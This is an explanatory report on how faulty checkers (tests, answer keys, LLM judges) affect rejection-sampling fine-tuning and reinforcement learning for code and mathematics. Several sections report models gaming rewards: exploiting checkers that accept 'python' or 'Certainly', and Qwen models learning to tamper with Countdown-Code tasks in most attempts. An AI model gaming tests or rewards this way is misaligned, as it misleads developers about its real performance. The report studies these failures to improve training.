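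The same benchmark also accepts wrong code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched for incorrect fixes that pass the tests and, according to Gupta and Joshi, found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests can accept only one way of fixing a bug and still leave other behaviour unchecked.

### Conditions that the task never set

If a task has no tests, a developer can have a language model write the checker. *VerifierBench* tested 19 models on writing checkers for 222 tasks. For each task, the model received the instructions and environment and could test its checker on its own solutions. The researchers then ran the checker on hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions, but rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid ones.

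In one task, an AI customer-service agent for a bank must submit a credit-card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools, to catch unrelated changes to the bank's records. The list left out a query that looks up the customer's past disputes, although the task allows this query and it changes nothing. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they included the query.

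GPT-6 Astra's own trial couldn't have exposed the mistake, because the solution it tried didn't use the query. The trial failed anyway because the model had used up its allowance for running code, and it submitted the checker before any valid solution had passed. Of the 16 checkers examined that had conditions the task didn't justify, eight had been tried only on solutions that met the unjustified condition. For the other eight, no valid solution had passed in full.

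Model-written tests for software repair have similar problems. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the tests in Rajan's study were defective and rejected the reference fix. Rajan cites another study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct fixes and rejected incorrect ones.

### Wrong references

Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgments on steps in math solutions. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

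When the answer key is wrong, a checker rejects every right answer and accepts only outputs that repeat the key's mistake. Often no output repeats it, so the prompt drops out of the data. But if the model tends to make the same mistake, many wrong outputs may pass.

An incomplete answer key can also make a checker reject correct answers. In one surveyed study, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use them as false labels. They found that 16.4% of these answers were correct and had been rejected because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

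In formal mathematics, an audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements (true for trivial reasons) and unprovable ones. Lean will accept a proof of a vacuous statement, but it will reject every attempt at an unprovable one, however good the mathematics.

### LLM judges and the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi find that LLM judges mostly err by accepting bad outputs. One likely reason is that a judge responds to a solution's wording as well as its logic. In one study, a model trained to score well with a judge of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in score when researchers rephrased its solutions. The accuracy of general-purpose judges also fell by about 20 points on hard items. Adding more judges may help less than expected because their errors overlap. By one estimate, a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.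 Judges can also wrongly accept outputs designed to exploit their weaknesses far more often than ordinary outputs.

Some judges err mostly by rejecting sound solutions. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on the 859 solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini missed 9 of the 304 flawed solutions but wrongly found fault with 93 of the 555 sound ones. Its instructions listed the six error types to look for, which may have made it stricter. The LLM judges in *Mining or Synthesis?* were also told to fail flawed reasoning, but they were far more lenient than the human experts.

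Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs more by accepting bad outputs or by rejecting good ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family. The next table compares checkers for which both error rates are available. The reward model and the rubric judge come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Checker | Material | Bad accepted | Good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker (Cai and colleagues) | Answers to MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
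| LLM judge (Cai and colleagues) | Answers to MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Solutions, with artificially corrupted ones as the bad outputs | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak rubric judge | Single criteria for science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mang and colleagues) | Reasoning behind right answers | 3.0% | 16.8% |
| Model-written checkers (*VerifierBench*) | Agents' actions and code changes | at most 3.7–20.8% | 29.8–78.9% |

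The test materials differ too much to rank the checkers, but the table supports the claim that a checker's family doesn't determine which way it errs. Four of the six checkers are language models that judge outputs directly, and they err in both directions. Huang and colleagues tested a narrower task, giving general-purpose models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters the answer key and asking only whether two final answers were equivalent. At least 94% of the answers these models accepted were right, close to the figure for rule-based checkers.

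Checkers written by the same models also accept different shares of valid solutions depending on what they test. On average, the model-written checkers in *VerifierBench* accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they checked which functions an agent called and with what arguments, 40.2% when they checked code changes, and 27.7% when they checked an agent's interactions or their results.

The evidence on whether a checker's author affects which way it errs is weaker. MBPP's original tests err by accepting bad outputs and many of SWE-bench's by rejecting good ones, and no language model wrote either set. *VerifierBench* can't fairly test whether published checkers err by accepting and model-written ones by rejecting, although its results might suggest this. It excluded 45 of 267 tasks because the published checkers or answer keys were faulty. Of those checkers, 35 counted skipped tests as passes,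 but a single programming error caused all 35 faults. The published checkers that remained had to agree with every label. A fair comparison would require people and models to write checkers for the same tasks, and a separate standard to judge both.

The number of good outputs a task allows may predict false rejects better than who wrote the checker's conditions. A sum has one right answer in a few common forms, while a bug may have many good fixes, and an agent can often reach the same result by several routes. The more good outputs there are, the harder it is for anyone to write conditions that accept them all. False accepts depend more on how much of the task the conditions leave untested, so a task with many good outputs and many unstated requirements can produce both kinds of error.

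## What do models learn from filtered code and mathematics data?

A checker's error rates don't show how much its errors affect the trained model, so researchers filter outputs in different ways, fine-tune the same model on each resulting dataset and compare the scores. Training on wrong code or reasoning usually lowers scores, often by a few points. The harm from losing good outputs is harder to isolate, because a strict filter also changes which problems remain in the data.

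### One model under many filters

Working at the AI company Cohere, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments for *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025). A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote programming problems, solutions and the unit tests that checked them. For most of the filters, the researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 70,000 solutions that passed. Each time, they added the same 70,000 public examples of competition code and a small share of other material. They trained three models per filter with different random seeds and averaged the results.

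The score is pass@1, the percentage of tasks that a model solves with its first program. The table shows the main comparisons, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Change in the synthetic data | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Tests that target edge cases, instead of basic tests | +3 |
| Tests that tell rival solutions apart, instead of edge-case tests | +1 |
| Two required tests instead of one | +3 |
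| Three or four required tests instead of two | Lower |
| More hard problems and fewer easy ones | +6 |
| Passing instead of failing solutions to the same problems | +3 |

The datasets in each comparison were the same size, so the scores don't reflect one drawback of a strict filter. A developer who can draw only a fixed number of samples ends up with fewer examples. As Gureja and colleagues acknowledge, pass@1 also doesn't measure whether code is readable, efficient or easy to maintain. The model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger one might respond differently.

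### The cost of false accepts

Comparing passing and failing solutions gives the clearest evidence that correctness matters. Gureja and colleagues collected about 41,000 solutions of each kind to the same problems. The "passing" solutions passed an average of 85% of their tests, and the "failing" ones 5%. Because the problems were identical, the 3-point difference must come from the solutions. Faulty tests can't explain much of it, since another solution to the same problem passed most of the same tests.

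But the checker would have rejected these failing programs. A program it wrongly accepts probably has a subtler bug, such as crashing on an empty list, and may do less damage than one that fails almost every test.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage grows with the share of bad examples. They had Google's Gemma-2-27B write solutions to competition problems that relied on made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these solutions in different proportions with ones that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on each mixture.

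| Share of deliberately flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate error rates, because the model trained on 25% flawed solutions did about as well as one trained on human-written solutions (17%). A developer choosing a filter would instead compare it with the 23% that the same model reached without the flawed solutions. By that comparison, making a quarter of the solutions flawed caused a third of the accuracy drop seen when all of them were flawed. Trained only on flawed solutions, the model did worse than before fine-tuning, when it solved 12% of the problems without examples in its prompt. The flawed solutions ended in wrong answers, so an answer key would have caught them.

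The comparison of basic with edge-case tests comes closer to isolating false accepts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the basic tests from the problem alone. It wrote the edge-case tests from the problem, a candidate solution and the basic tests, looking for logic that the basic tests had missed. A program that passes the basic tests but fails the edge-case tests is often a false accept of the basic tests. The 3-point gain from removing such programs is therefore evidence that false accepts are harmful, although the edge-case tests may also have changed the mix of problems.

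A human audit found that the basic tests were weak. Gureja and colleagues gave programming experts 300 Python samples, 200 that the basic tests had accepted and 100 that they had rejected. The experts judged 21% of the test suites both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Junior experts then wrote more tests, which senior experts reviewed and extended. The verdicts of the original and expert tests agreed little more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

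Among the rejected programs, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. If about the same share would have passed the senior experts' tests, a kappa of 0.07 implies that only about 57% of the accepted programs passed the senior experts' tests. The contamination share would then be about 43%, and passing the basic tests would raise the chance that a program was good only from 49% to 57%.

### How imitation spreads a wrong step

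A checker usually gives one verdict on a whole solution, but fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every step. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this mismatch in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One round of RFT on the fine-tuned model's own solutions then improved accuracy about as much as doubling the data from the stronger models.

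Next, Setlur and colleagues kept the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of accepted solutions from 10,000 to as many as 128,000. Accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They attribute this to wrong and irrelevant steps that the answer check doesn't detect.

For example, suppose some accepted solutions to problems about boxes convert the total to dozens and back again. The conversion doesn't help, but training raises its probability just as it does for the necessary steps. The model learns to convert to dozens whenever it sees boxes, and on a new problem it may forget to convert back. Collecting more accepted solutions brings in more copies of the habit, so a larger dataset doesn't remove it. (Training on up to 16 solutions per problem could also make the model overfit to those problems, and the decline in accuracy doesn't by itself separate the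 two explanations.)

Rejected solutions can help because they show which steps tend to precede failure. Setlur and colleagues use a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

advantage of a step = chance of a right answer after the step − chance of a right answer before it

A harmless but irrelevant step has an advantage near zero, and a harmful step has a negative advantage. To find harmful steps, the researchers sample continuations from steps in a rejected solution and pick the first step after which most of them fail. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer a correct solution over the rejected one, cut off at that step. They show that this is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage.

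This method performed about as well as training on eight times as much accepted data. Contrasting correct solutions with whole rejected ones brought little further improvement as the number of problems grew, so the benefit depends on finding the step that went wrong.

The method still relies on the answer key to decide which attempts failed. If a problem has two boxes of two pens, adding two and two instead of multiplying them gives the right answer, so the step doesn't get a negative advantage. With three boxes, the same mistake gives five instead of six, and the contrast with correct solutions can discourage it. Rejected solutions can therefore reduce such reasoning errors only if the errors sometimes produce an answer that the checker rejects.

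### The cost of false rejects

Gureja and colleagues varied how many tests a solution had to pass. Requiring a second test helped, but requiring a third and fourth lowered the model's score. The more tests the filter required, the fewer hard problems remained, according to difficulty ratings from Command A, a Cohere language model.

A toy example shows how this can happen if the tests contain mistakes, especially the tests for hard problems. Suppose a good program has a 95% chance of passing each test on an easy problem and a 70% chance on a hard one, while a bad program has a 40% chance on either. Suppose also that the test results are independent of each other.

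| Tests required | Good programs accepted, easy problems | Good programs accepted, hard problems | Bad programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 49% | 16% |
| 4 | 81% | 24% | 3% |

The second test removes more than half of the bad programs that passed the first. Two more tests remove most of the remaining bad programs, but also half of the remaining good solutions to hard problems. Whether these two tests improve the data depends on how much the model would have learned from the good solutions they remove.

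In the real experiment, DeepSeek-V3 probably also wrote more wrong solutions to hard problems, so some of those problems may be missing because their solutions were correctly rejected. The audit suggests that false rejects were common too, because 49% of the rejected programs passed the junior experts' tests. But this figure may be too high. A correct test suite rejects only wrong programs, so the suites that reviewers had confirmed as correct should have produced no false rejects. Yet for those suites, kappa rose only to 0.09. Either the reviewers missed faulty tests, or faulty programs passed the experts' own tests.

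Gureja and colleagues separately tested the value of hard problems. They built two datasets, each with 40% medium problems. One had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other had 20% hard and 40% easy. To find enough examples, they accepted any program that passed at least 60% of its tests. The model trained on more hard problems scored 6 points higher, even though hard prompts tend to have a higher contamination share. This gap was twice the difference between training on passing and failing solutions. The comparison supports the claim that losing hard problems hurts performance, whether or not the rejected solutions were correct.

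A lower pass threshold can recover good programs that fail a faulty test. Gureja and colleagues got their best results in most programming languages by accepting programs that passed 60% to 80% of their tests, but the benefit depended on the quality of the tests. On LBPP, a difficult human-written benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% raised scores by about 1 point with edge-case tests but reduced them by half a point with basic ones. The pattern is plausible, but with only three training runs per condition, differences this small could be chance.

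A partial pass is useful evidence that a program is good only if bad programs fail most of the tests. Suppose each program faces ten tests, and a good solution to a hard problem passes each one 70% of the time. That solution has a 3% chance of passing all ten and a 65% chance of passing at least seven. If the tests are strong and a bad program passes each one 40% of the time, lowering the threshold from ten to seven raises the share of bad programs accepted from almost zero to about 5%. If the tests are weak and a bad program passes each one 80% of the time, that share rises from 11% to 88%.

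Different selections of data can work about equally well. In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the solution it considered correct, without running any tests. Models trained on these choices did about as well as those trained on solutions that passed the edge-case tests, although the two kinds of filter agreed on only about a third of the data. A false reject may therefore do little harm if similar examples remain.

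The loss of unusual solutions is harder to assess. Tests written by one model may favour its own programming style, so Gureja and colleagues also tried tests from three models. The score rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but fell by 1 point in Python and barely changed in JavaScript. The most direct experiment on harm from false rejects would be to have experts identify wrongly rejected programs, then train one model with those programs and another without them, but Gureja and colleagues did not run it.

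### Training on wrong answers

If leaving out hard problems harms training, including them with wrong answers might be better. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to write shorter solutions, using either all 1,000 examples or only the 421 with correct answers. Accuracy was higher with the full set on the mathematics contests AIME 2025 (50.0% versus 43.3%) and HMMT 2025 (53.3% versus 33.3%).

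Fan and colleagues conclude that failed attempts contain useful reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and correcting mistakes. But the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, and the filter had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so the gap there is two problems. The experiment shows that the filtered dataset as a whole was worse, but it doesn't show that a wrong answer is as useful as a right answer to the same problem.

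Chandra and colleagues came closer to that comparison. Gemma-2-27B wrote up to 64 solutions to each problem. They built one dataset from the solutions with right answers and another of equal size from solutions with wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter model after training on each dataset, and on human-written solutions where these exist.

| Task | Human-written solutions | Model's wrong answers | Model's right answers |
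|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | – | 16% | 36% |

Right answers were better on every task except GSM8K, where wrong answers had a small advantage. The right and wrong answers there came from different mixes of problems, which may explain the result. Gemma gave at least one right answer to 6,913 GSM8K questions, but at least one wrong answer to only 594. The researchers drew 594 of the right answers at random, so most came from questions that Gemma never got wrong. The wrong answers came from questions that it sometimes missed, which were presumably harder.

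The gap was largest on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach an exact target. The wrong Countdown solutions followed the rules but missed the target, so they never showed a successful search. Wrong solutions to other tasks often had only local mistakes. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer solutions from each of two models and found only minor problems in six from one model and seven from the other.

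Large parts of some wrong solutions are unsound. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) sorted 601 wrong solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning by type of error. Six types covered 93.5% of them, and an error near the start usually carried through to the end. If the same mistake recurs in many training examples, the model can learn it as a method.

Chandra and colleagues also found fundamental flaws in four of ten right-answer solutions from Gemma and two of ten from a Qwen model. One problem asks how many four-course programmes a student can choose from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are required. Gemma's solution reached the right answer, nine, but only because it counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times and missed the six with only one. Accepting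 this solution would be a false accept, whereas a checker would have correctly rejected the solutions in the wrong-answer datasets.

The advantage of wrong model-written solutions over correct human-written ones doesn't show that RFT can work without a checker. Chandra and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to style, because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. When Gemma rephrased the human solutions to competition problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. In RFT, the accepted and rejected outputs usually come from the same model, so the rejected ones have no such advantage over the accepted ones.

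Wrong attempts are more useful when the training text identifies them as wrong. Deng and colleagues did this by placing them before a correct solution in every example. With the same average number of wrong attempts, accuracy on competition problems was 43.2% when the attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they repeated the most common wrong answer.

### When filtering brings no gain

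In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that no answer filter clearly improved on using all the answers. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. For each filter, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the accepted answers and measured its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy in mathematics |
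|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6% |
| A random half | 64.8% |
| The shortest answers to each question | 63.7% |
| Answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 61.4% |

Models trained on the random half scored 3.4 points higher than models trained on the judged answers. This gap is more than twice its standard error, so the judge probably made the data worse. In code and science, too, training on all the answers worked about as well as training on those kept by the best filters.

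None of the code filters that Guha and colleagues list for this experiment runs a test, though the team had used unit tests for an earlier dataset. The filters include an LLM judge, agreement among the answers, length rules and a text classifier. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that better tests improve the data, although Gureja and colleagues cite the study as evidence that filtering with model-written tests brought no gain.

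The strength of the model that wrote the answers may explain part of the difference. If DeepSeek-R1 answered most questions correctly, a filter had few bad answers to remove. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers without an answer key and may have wrongly rejected correct but difficult reasoning. Guha and colleagues gained much more by replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, which raised accuracy in mathematics from 64.8% to 71.6%, even though QwQ-32B scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several benchmarks.

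The amount of spare data also matters. Guha and colleagues had 16 answers to each mathematics question, and randomly discarding half of them lowered the score by at most about a point. In that setting, a scattered false reject is unlikely to matter. The filter in *Hint Tuning* kept only 421 of 1,000 examples and removed most of the long solutions, so the model had few long solutions to learn from.

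### Patterns that no checker tests

A model can also learn an unwanted habit from examples that are individually correct. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced such habits in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. The data came from many sources, each with its own quirks of wording and format.

In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. The dataset also used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in 65% of its answers. Tülu 3 can't run Python while answering, so it sometimes invents SymPy's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. Checking the training data against an answer key wouldn't catch this problem, because a solution that uses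 SymPy can be correct.

In another case, about 250 training examples corrected false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these corrections and of examples that accepted true claims. Removing corrections or adding examples that accepted true claims made the models deny fewer true claims, and every model still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

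Tülu 3's developers didn't create this imbalance with an RFT filter, but a checker with systematic false rejects could. Suppose a checker accepted every correct denial of a false claim and wrongly rejected every confirmation of a true one. The remaining examples would all be correct denials. The model could then learn to deny true claims even though the checker had made no false accepts.

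## Do findings from reinforcement learning carry over to fine-tuning on accepted outputs?

Most experiments on training with faulty checkers use reinforcement learning, not RFT. Both methods raise the probability of whatever the checker accepts, but reinforcement learning can spread a mistake further. In a single RFT pass, the only false accepts in the training data are ones the original model wrote. Reinforcement learning can make a rare false accept common by rewarding it, sampling it more often and rewarding it again. RFT behaves more like reinforcement learning as the number of rounds grows.

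### The two updates

In a single RFT pass, the accepted set stays fixed during training, and rejected outputs have a weight of 0 in the loss. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as reward-weighted imitation without negative examples, and explains that leaving them out keeps training stable.

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs per prompt from the current model. Each output gets the weight

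weight = (its verdict − the group's average verdict) / standard deviation of the group's verdicts

If the checker accepts two of eight outputs, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted outputs get a weight of about 1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6, so training makes the rejected outputs less likely. The cycle then repeats with new outputs from the updated model, often hundreds of times. If the checker accepts all eight outputs or none, every weight is zero. When all eight are accepted, RFT would train on all of them, so easy prompts tend to dominate its data.

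*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the methods on counting problems with the same prompts and an exact checker. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with RAFT, a form of RFT repeated with fresh samples throughout training. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Model and study | Before training | One RFT pass | Repeated RFT | GRPO |
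|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Chaudhry) | 67.3% | 66.9% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Xiong and colleagues) | 23.6% | – | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Xiong and colleagues) | 13.1% | – | 25.9% | 28.4% |

Chaudhry's repeated RFT had three rounds, while GRPO drew new samples 300 times. The extra rounds recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between one RFT pass and GRPO. Xiong and colleagues' repeated RFT came much closer to GRPO, and a correction for slightly outdated samples raised it to 56.1% and 27.6%. The number of rounds may explain the difference between the studies, but so may the data, since Chaudhry's comparison used 73 prompts and Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000.

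### Why repeated RFT approaches reinforcement learning

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof that connects the two methods. Write u for the new model's probability of an output divided by the original model's. The new model's acceptance rate, which reinforcement learning tries to raise, equals the average of V × u over the original model's outputs. Because u is always at least 1 + log u,

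acceptance rate of the new model ≥ average of V × (1 + log u)

The original model is fixed, so training can raise the right-hand side only by raising the log-probability of accepted outputs, which is what RFT does. Before training changes the model, u is 1 and the two sides have the same value and slope, so the first small step of RFT goes in the same direction as a basic reinforcement-learning step. As the model changes, the difference between the two sides grows and the old samples become a poorer guide.

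Drawing new samples from the current model makes the two sides equal again. Doing this after every small step is a basic form of reinforcement learning, even without negative weights, because probabilities add up to 1 and raising the probability of accepted outputs lowers the probability of the others. With fresh samples, subtracting the group's average verdict leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and mainly makes the steps less erratic. The negative weights still have some effect in practice. Xiong and colleagues found that repeated RFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

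The proof concerns the acceptance rate, not the share of good outputs. Both methods count a false accept as a success.

### The signal factor

For random errors, a single number summarises how much a checker's verdicts reveal about quality:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

The checker from the first section accepted 10 of 40 bad outputs and rejected 6 of 60 good ones, so J is 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65. A good output earns an average reward of 0.90 and a bad one 0.25, and J is the difference between them. A perfect checker would give a difference of 1. Cai and colleagues express this as

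average reward = J × (1 if the output is good, 0 if it is bad) + false-accept rate

The last term is the same for every output, so comparing outputs within a group removes it. The remaining signal is 65% as strong as it would be with a perfect checker.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how checker errors affect GRPO in a simplified model of training. The share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero if J is positive, doesn't change systematically if J is zero, and grows if J is negative. The size of J mostly affects speed. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. By the same rule, it would take about one and a half times as many when J is 0.65.

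The sign of J has the same meaning for RFT. J is positive when good outputs pass more often than bad ones, and only then does the accepted set contain a larger share of good outputs than the original samples. The size of J is less informative. The checker in the example has a J of 0.65 and accepts 54 good outputs and 10 bad ones. A checker with no false accepts and a 35% false-reject rate has the same J, but it would accept 39 good outputs and no bad ones. In the simplified model, GRPO would learn at nearly the same speed from either checker, but one RFT pass would train on data containing 15.6% bad outputs with the first checker and on clean data with the second.

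The formula also assumes that errors are random. Suppose instead that all ten false accepts add the number of boxes to the number of pens, and that the checker accepts every solution that does this.

| Output | Number | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad, adds boxes to pens | 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Bad, other mistakes | 30 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

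J is 0.65 in both cases. But when the checker's errors are systematic, adding boxes to pens earns more reward than solving the problem correctly, so reinforcement learning leads the model to make this mistake more often. This raises the false-accept rate and lowers J. If this became the model's only mistake, the false-accept rate would be 100% and J would be −0.10.

Cai and colleagues use the formula to correct the reward by subtracting the false-accept rate and dividing the result by J. In the example, an accepted output would then count as 1.15 and a rejected one as −0.38, so good outputs would average 1 and bad ones 0. Plain RFT can't use this correction because it gives rejected outputs no weight. The correction also depends on the errors being random. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that such methods brought no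 significant improvement when the errors depended on the question.

### Random errors in experiments

Models trained by reinforcement learning can improve despite many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct.

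However, in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was still 0.4. When Egashira and colleagues randomly rejected half of the correct answers in experiments on decimal arithmetic, Qwen3-1.7B reached 84.1% instead of 85.6%, but OLMo3-7B reached only 80.0% instead of 93.5%. Every run stopped after 500 steps, so a model that learned more slowly may not have had time to catch up. False accepts also seem to do more harm than false rejects at the same J. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker.

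*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compares learning from rewards with selecting outputs. Hou trained OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter model, on grade-school problems and reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts at random. Two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that a correct checker produced, so the errors did not clearly reduce the improvement.

Hou then used the same faulty checker to choose one of 32 sampled answers to each question. With correct verdicts, 77% of the chosen answers were right, but with 10% of verdicts reversed, only 53% were. Choosing answers this way is close to building an RFT dataset with one accepted output per prompt, and almost half of that dataset would be wrong. Hou didn't train a model on the chosen answers, but the result still shows why a developer shouldn't assume that RFT tolerates an error rate just because reinforcement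 learning does. Reinforcement learning averages its errors over many fresh samples, while a single RFT pass trains repeatedly on the same false accepts.

### False accepts that a model learns to produce

Egashira and colleagues also changed their arithmetic checker so that it accepted any output with a particular feature, even if the answer was wrong. The table shows how often the trained models answered correctly on the first attempt.

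| What the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only correct answers | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the 10% tolerance, the false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from and their accuracy plateaued. "Certainly" had a similar effect because the models mostly added it to sound solutions. "Python" caused a collapse because the models began replacing the real calculation with code-like text and an invented result.

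The outcome depended on how often the original model showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour occurred with correct answers. Common behaviours that occurred with wrong answers caused collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse, perhaps because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

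A single RFT pass limits this process. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are correct, and another 5% are wrong but contain "python". The checker accepts both kinds, so "python" outputs make up 20% of the training data. A model that matched its data would produce them four times as often as before, which is harmful but far from a collapse. To go further, the developer would have to sample from the new model and train again. (A later section examines what happens over repeated rounds.)

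Systematic false rejects did much less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. This finding may not transfer to one RFT pass, because the original model wrote almost all of its answers in English and the accepted set would have been nearly empty.

### Leaky code tests

The false accepts in Egashira and colleagues' experiments were artificial. Zhang studied natural ones by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One group of five runs used MBPP's original tests as the reward, and another used the extended tests. After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward, but their pass rate on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower (upper confidence bound 0.75 points).

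The models don't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests was about 15% both early and late in training, and the untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. This may be partly because the group-relative weights are the same for a correct program and a wrong one when both pass, so training doesn't favour the wrong one.

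Because the original model already wrote these wrong programs, RFT would accept them too. The study is therefore closer to RFT than the experiments with "python". It suggests that natural false accepts can inflate a checker's pass rate without doing measurable harm. But training with either set of tests raised the pass rate on held-out MBPP tasks by less than 3 points, so there was little improvement for false accepts to reduce. Gureja and colleagues' 3-point gain from stricter tests is more direct evidence about fine-tuning.

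### Cheating inherited from accepted outputs

Fine-tuning data can also cause problems that appear only during later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built number puzzles that a model could pass either by solving them or by tampering with the task. When they trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat.

They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were cheats. After fine-tuning, the six models still almost never cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, however, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their attempts. The others cheated much less, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all.

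Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, varying the share that contained cheating solutions between 5%, 10% and 20%. At 5%, cheating began later in reinforcement learning than at the higher shares. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also tried removing every cheating solution before fine-tuning. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

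A stronger model wrote the examples, rather than the model being trained, but the filter worked the same way as in RFT. The result matters when RFT precedes reinforcement learning, because a test right after fine-tuning would have found almost no cheating in the two models that later cheated most.

### Dependence on Qwen models and familiar benchmarks

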